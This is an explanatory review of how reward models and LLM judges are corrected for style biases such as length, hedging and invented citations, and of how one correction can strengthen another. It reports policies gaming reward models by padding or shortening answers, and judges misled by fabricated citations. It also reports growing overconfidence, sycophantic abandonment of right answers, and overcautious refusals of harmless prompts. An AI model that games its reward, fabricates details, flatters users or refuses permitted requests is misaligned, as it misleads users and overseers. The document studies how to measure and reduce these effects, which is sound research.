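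| FsfairX | Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

A reward model unaffected by style would be about equally accurate in the easy setting and the hard setting, where the correct answer is the plainer one. Post-hoc calibration nearly achieved this for GRM, but it overcorrected FsfairX, which became much more accurate in the hard setting than in the easy one. Average accuracy barely changed, so the correction mostly replaced some mistakes with others.

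CIRM left the accuracy gap between the easy and hard settings almost as wide as before, which suggests that it removed little of the bias. Shinoda and colleagues count the method's stable accuracy in the easy setting as a strength, but some of that accuracy came from the bias, so a successful correction should lower it.

They also used the corrected reward models to label preference data and trained policies on the labels. With GRM's labels, a Llama 3 policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, although its answers were no shorter. A Gemma 2 policy improved by less than half a point and did slightly worse on MT-Bench. The gains are mixed, and it isn't clear that reduced bias produced them.

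### Choosing corrections for each dataset

BiasReducer, published in September 2026, chooses corrections separately for each set of answers and can apply several at once. It can correct for seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

Liu and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the reward model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers. Researchers usually work out what an autoencoder's features mean after training, but they assigned meanings to seven of the features in advance. They trained the length feature to follow differences in word count and to respond in the right direction when a language model lengthened or shortened an answer. For hedging, they used only naturally occurring differences, not rewrites. The assigned features had an average correlation of 0.55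 with their intended properties, compared with 0.26 for the best matches in an ordinary autoencoder.

The second step finds the direction C in which h tends to change as a feature increases. BiasReducer then edits the weights of the final layer:

w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C

If w = (0.5, 1) and C = (1, 0), setting λ to 1 gives w′ = (0, 1), so the first component no longer affects the score, as in the projection example. Setting λ to 1.5 gives (−0.25, 1), so the first component, which used to raise the score, now lowers it. For each feature, BiasReducer uses the strength that changes the rewards most while reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by at most 2 points.

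Finally, for a new set of answers, it ranks the features by how strongly they vary with the reward and by how much each edit would change the scores. It applies up to four edits and doesn't need to know which answers people preferred. On JudgeBiasBench, the selected edits included the most helpful one in 30 of 35 cases (86%). A random choice of four of the seven edits would include it 57% of the time.

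The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. The middle column shows accuracy after further training with a version of RRM, the method that borrows answers from other prompts.

| Test | Original | Further training | BiasReducer | Gain from BiasReducer, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
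| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

An edit to the final layer did better than further training on all three tests. On RM-Bench-Hard, the edit raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 44.8% for chat, from 32.4% to 43.7% for code and from 40.9% to 48.0% for mathematics. Much of the bias remains, since the more elaborate wrong answer still scored higher more than half the time in each subject.

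These tests also can't show whether an edit removed a reward model's bias toward elaborate answers or reversed it. In RM-Bench-Hard and Arena-StyleConflict, the answer counted as right is always the plainer or shorter one, so a model that penalizes elaborate answers will score well. This matters for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, whose length edit had a strength of 1.5. A single edit raised this model's accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 4.0 points when every edit was fixed at a strength of 1, and by 16.4 points when strengths were chosen separately for each feature. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from pushing the model past neutral. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy reduces overcorrection but doesn't prevent it.

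Policies trained on an edited reward model wrote shorter answers of similar quality, which is some evidence that the edits help in practice. But the published gains don't isolate the effect of the hedging edit, so they can't show whether BiasReducer makes reward models fairer to hedged answers.

### Penalizing length while training the policy

A developer can also leave a biased reward model as it is and correct the reward during policy training. The usual method subtracts a penalty that grows with the answer's length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that this lets a policy raise its reward by writing less, even if its answers get no better. In their experiment, the penalty lowered the original reward at every strength they tried.

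Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

new reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length)

The average covers the answers sampled for the same prompt, so a prompt that needs long answers doesn't incur a larger penalty. The researchers set α to 0.33. Under this formula, halving an answer of average length adds about 0.10 to a reward of 0.9 but only 0.01 to a reward of 0.1. Subtracting 0.2 times the relative length instead would add 0.10 in both cases, so a policy could gain as much by shortening a bad answer as a good one.

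The formula requires positive rewards, since shrinking a negative one would favor longer answers. The rewards in the chat experiments meet this condition because Li and colleagues, to make training more stable, compared each answer's score with that of a reference answer and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Some of the shortcut remains, because GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread within the group. If all the answers to a prompt are equally poor, the shortest is still favored.

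The results are strong. The table shows scores and average lengths on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark graded by an LLM judge.

| Policy | Training | Score | Length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 |

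Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers, while GR³ kept the larger policy's answers near 1,170 tokens and raised its score slightly more, so the improvement didn't require the extra length. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalized padding in the mathematics experiment by Fein and colleagues. Even so, a policy evidently could gain reward from it by writing more in chat.

Subtracting a penalty can still work when the policy can't exploit it. Huang and colleagues had reward models score five existing answers to each prompt and trained policies on the best and worst. For a Llama 3 policy and the reward model FsfairX, a simple length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 50.0%, close to the 51.4% from post-hoc calibration. The answers were already written, so the policy couldn't respond to the penalty by writing ever shorter ones.

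These corrections adjust only for length. A policy can still raise its reward through bold text or confident wording, and the original bias remains when the reward model is used elsewhere, such as in best-of-n sampling.

### Warning a judge about bias

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues tested two ways to correct an LLM judge using words. The first adds a warning to the judge's instructions that describes a particular bias. In the second, called self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, analyzes whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again.

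The table shows accuracy on three of their tests, each with 500 questions. The wrong answers had invented citations in the authority test, assertive wording in the confidence test and professional formatting in the formatting test.

| Judge | Method | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard prompt | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Warning | 90.6% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
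| Claude Opus 4.6 | Self-debiasing | 84.4% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard prompt | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Warning | 82.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Self-debiasing | 82.4% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Standard prompt | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Warning | 74.8% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Self-debiasing | 65.6% | 96.2% | 95.6% |

The warning helped most with invented citations, which had misled the judges most. It lowered accuracy on formatting for all three, but by at most four answers out of 500, which could be due to chance.

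Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 authority errors with the standard prompt. The warning fixed 62 of them, and self-debiasing fixed 28. When it reviewed its verdicts for self-debiasing, Claude often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false but still judged its choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The warning made it discount citations before it chose an answer.

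Claude's accuracy on the authority test was 84.4% when Yin and colleagues named the bias it should look for in its verdict, and 80.8% when they asked it to look for "any systematic bias". A developer who doesn't know which bias to expect can still use self-debiasing, but may gain less from it. Self-debiasing also takes more compute than a warning, since the judge has to run additional times for each comparison.

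In these tests, as in those for BiasReducer, the suspicious feature always appears in the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would get a perfect score on the authority test. That judge would do badly on medical answers that cite real trials. Testing the warning on correct answers with genuine citations would show whether it makes judges distrust those too.

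## Does removing one bias strengthen another?

Removing one bias can strengthen another, although the direct evidence is thin. In one training experiment, a length penalty made a small policy's answers shorter, but the answers also expressed more confidence, and more of those to open-ended questions were wrong. Nobody knows how common such side effects are, because researchers who correct a reward model rarely measure what else changes in the resulting policy's answers.

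### How one correction can affect another feature

A hedge makes an answer longer, so a preference for length and a preference for confidence can partly cancel each other. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 for each word and subtracts 0.30 for a hedge. A seven-word hedge then adds 0.35 for its length and loses 0.30 for hedging, a net gain of 0.05. If a developer removes the length bonus, the same hedge lowers the reward by 0.30. Training will then make such hedges rarer and the policy's answers more confident, even though the penalty for hedging hasn't changed.

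*Reward Bias Substitution*, a May 2026 paper by a team including Fein and Lamparth, is named for a problem in which correcting one bias shifts a policy toward or away from another irrelevant feature without improving its answers. The paper cites a precedent from image recognition, where training a model not to use one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

Removing one bias can strengthen another only if the reward model has several, as the one in the paper's experiment does. The paper describes an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy that tested this model on 17 features of answers. The model favored ten that a strong LLM judge disliked, including made-up supporting details and an invented quotation from a named official.

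Removing one bias can strengthen another only if the two features also occur together. The researchers analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the writer's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A reward for brevity might therefore encourage flattery, though this correlation can't establish that.

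### What a length penalty did in training

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (tokens / 100)

The experiment used length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At λ = 8, cutting 25 tokens is worth 2 points. The policies were then tested on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which require written answers. For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was right.

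| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the strongest penalty (λ = 8), the policy became less accurate and slightly more confident, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. All these changes were statistically significant, but most were not at λ = 4. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so RLHF by itself didn't cause the damage. A developer who looked only at length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

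Overconfidence rose mostly because accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounted for 4.

Substitution explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy, because a policy can leave out "I'm not sure, but" without changing its answer to a trivia question. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence influenced the penalized policies more strongly. They also didn't measure refusals, although they consider an increase unlikely. Training the policy to be brief could have lowered its accuracy in some other way. The results also varied between runs, and the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 was 29% to 52%.

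The strongest penalty was also larger than needed to correct the length bias. Unpenalized training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens. A penalty of 4 brought the length back to about where it started, and clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about a moderate one.

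Sycophancy didn't change significantly. As the penalty increased, the policies abandoned right answers 58%, 65% and 60% of the time after a user questioned them.

Other length corrections may push a policy toward caution or make a reward model more favorable to evasive answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three larger policies and still saw quality decline late in training. They attributed the decline to overcautious refusals, but gave examples rather than a comparison with unpenalized policies. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet gave less weight to training pairs that seemed to teach style biases. Some of those pairs favored a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. The retrained reward model's accuracy on one set of harmless prompts fell by 44 points, as it became more likely to favor short refusals.

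### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score from such a test can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, because the effect of a correction also depends on the policy that a developer trains with the corrected model.

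Let r be the original reward, r′ the corrected reward, R the true quality, and φ a list of features such as length and confidence. Let B be any score that depends only on the values of r, r′, R and φ for the test answers. By the theorem, there are four reference policies for which B is the same, but the correction has a different outcome under each.

An example with two stylistic features, adapted from the proof, shows how this happens. Measure length, confidence and quality in standard deviations, and let

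r = length + confidence + quality

r′ = confidence + quality

Suppose these three quantities follow a joint normal distribution in the reference policy's answers. Optimizing a reward that gives feature k a weight of c_k then changes the average of feature j by

(1/β) Σ c_k · correlation(j, k)

Rewarding one feature therefore also raises any feature that tends to accompany it. Compared with training on the original reward, removing the length bonus changes the average of feature j by −correlation(j, length)/β. The table sets β to 1.

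| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the reference policy's longer answers are less confident and slightly better. Rewarding length therefore kept confidence down and quality up, so removing that reward raises confidence and lowers quality. Test scores are the same in every row because the formulas for r and r′ don't change and neither do the test answers, which don't come from the reference policy.

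The theorem shows that a good test-set score can't guarantee a good outcome, but not that bad outcomes are common. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues that the paper cites, accuracy on RewardBench was a useful but incomplete guide to how the policies turned out. It had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with results under PPO.

Ranking tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction doubles every difference in reward, the rankings and the reward model's accuracy stay the same, but the correction has the same effect on training as halving β. For a policy that starts with an even split between formal and informal answers, doubling a formality bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 at β = 0.5 raises the share of formal answers after training from 73% to 88%.

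### Measuring the policy's own answers

To identify the outcome, a developer can train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare their answers. Call these policies π and π′. The two quantities to measure are

Δ_j = average of feature j under π′ − average under π

ΔJ = average true quality under π′ − average under π

A successful correction raises quality and leaves the other irrelevant features unchanged. It is an overcorrection if quality falls and those features don't change, and a substitution if quality doesn't improve and another feature shifts. The paper proves that these measurements are enough to tell the three outcomes apart, but this is true almost by definition, because the outcomes are defined by the same quantities. The hard part is measuring true quality and choosing which features to track.

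The definition also counts any shift in another feature, even one that weakens a bias. In the paper's own version of the proof, the second feature becomes less common after the correction. A developer therefore has to report the direction of each change to show whether another bias grew stronger.

To test for overcorrection, the paper recommends trying weaker corrections. If removing half of the length bonus improves quality but removing all of it doesn't, the full correction was too strong. If no weaker correction helps, the feature may have carried useful information.

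Checking with best-of-n sampling takes less compute because it needs no training. The researchers used it to retest the length calibration by Huang and colleagues, which had raised accuracy on RewardBench. Five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, with and without the calibration. A length-controlled comparison favored the calibrated choices for two reward models and the original choices for two others, with no clear difference for the fifth. The effects were small, with all win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. The largest loss was in mathematics, where AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

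The researchers also retested the probe-based correction by Fein and colleagues, which some of the researchers had helped develop. It improved the choices of four reward models, but its win rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 46.2%, lower than any win rate for the calibration. Because the researchers tracked only length in these tests, they couldn't tell whether the failures were substitutions or overcorrections.

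### When people want a longer answer

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people always prefer longer answers. But they also argue that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate by treating every preference for length as a mistake, even when people had good reason to want a longer answer.

They tested two of these corrections. One balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted the label, and the other, ODIN, discards a separate length score. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer.

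Their alternative keeps the separate length score and learns to weight it according to the prompt. Longer answers can then earn a higher reward when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation, even if they don't when it asks a simple factual question. The table gives their results as reported in *Reward Bias Substitution*. GPT-4o compared each corrected policy with a baseline policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. The baseline's answers averaged 261 tokens.

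| Correction | Won | Lost | Mean length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| ODIN | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Length weight that depends on the prompt | 37% | 28% | 228 |

Balancing the data made answers shorter than their pre-RLHF average of 198 tokens. The policy with the adaptive weight won more often than it lost and wrote shorter answers than the uncorrected policy. However, GPT-4o may itself favor longer answers, and the results seem to come from single training runs.

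The need for caution also depends on the prompt, so a correction that penalizes all qualifications equally could fail the same way uniform length corrections did.

### What published corrections report

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published corrections, including most of those that target length. None comes with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without strengthening another or overcorrecting.

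In five of the 30, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-n retests. In another 12, the policy's measured quality improved, but too few other features were tracked to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 give no separate measurement of the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

None of the surveyed papers measured confidence in the answers of an optimized policy, but this gap doesn't show that these corrections fail. The policy trained with Kim and colleagues' reward model, for example, nearly doubled its length-controlled win rate while writing shorter answers. That is a real improvement on the benchmark, though it doesn't show whether the policy became more confident when it was wrong.

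Crome came closer than most to testing this, because its developers also measured refusals of harmless prompts. With best-of-n sampling, the refusal rate was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected reward model. This is a small drawback if it is real, and a test of quality alone could easily have missed it.

BiasReducer, which the survey doesn't cover, provides more of the relevant evidence, including results for sycophancy. But its published results don't include unsupported confidence, the feature that increased in the length-penalty experiment.

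### What to track when correcting hedging, vagueness or formality

Most training evidence on substitution concerns length, so the side effects of correcting other parts of institutional prose are largely inferred. The table lists plausible side effects and ways to detect them.

| Correction | Possible side effect | What to measure in the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop penalizing hedges | Needless doubt about answers the policy usually gets right | Hedging rates for right and wrong answers separately |
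| Penalize vagueness | Invented figures, names or sources | Number of specific claims and the share that are true |
| Stop favoring formal wording | More flattery, or missing technical terms | Agreement with users' false claims, and accuracy on technical questions |

The overall hedging rate would be misleading, because an increase from 5% to 20% is an improvement only if the new hedges appear on wrong answers. Needless hedging on right answers is a real risk, since the correction by Fein and colleagues weakened the preference for direct answers even when they were right. Answer length is also worth tracking because each hedge adds words.

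Penalizing vagueness could be more dangerous. A policy that hasn't learned how fast glass flows might replace "extremely slowly" with "about a millimeter per century", which is more specific but false. The Skywork reward model might reward this change, since it already favors made-up supporting details. Bharadwaj and colleagues greatly reduced reward models' preference for vague answers, but they measured this on pairs of existing answers, so their results don't show what a policy would write in place of vague ones.

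Making writing less formal may also make it warmer, which has its own risks. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training five models on warmer conversations made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. The experiment changed warmth rather than formality, and it trained the models on demonstrations instead of using a reward model. A developer correcting for formality should still keep warmth constant in the training pairs, or at least measure it.

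For all three corrections, it would help to track length, stated confidence, refusals of harmless requests, and accuracy on open-ended questions. The theorem also gives a reason to repeat the test with at least two reference policies, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

Tracking more features makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests ten unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. A second set of training runs can show which changes are real. Even then, the policy could have changed in a way that nobody measured.
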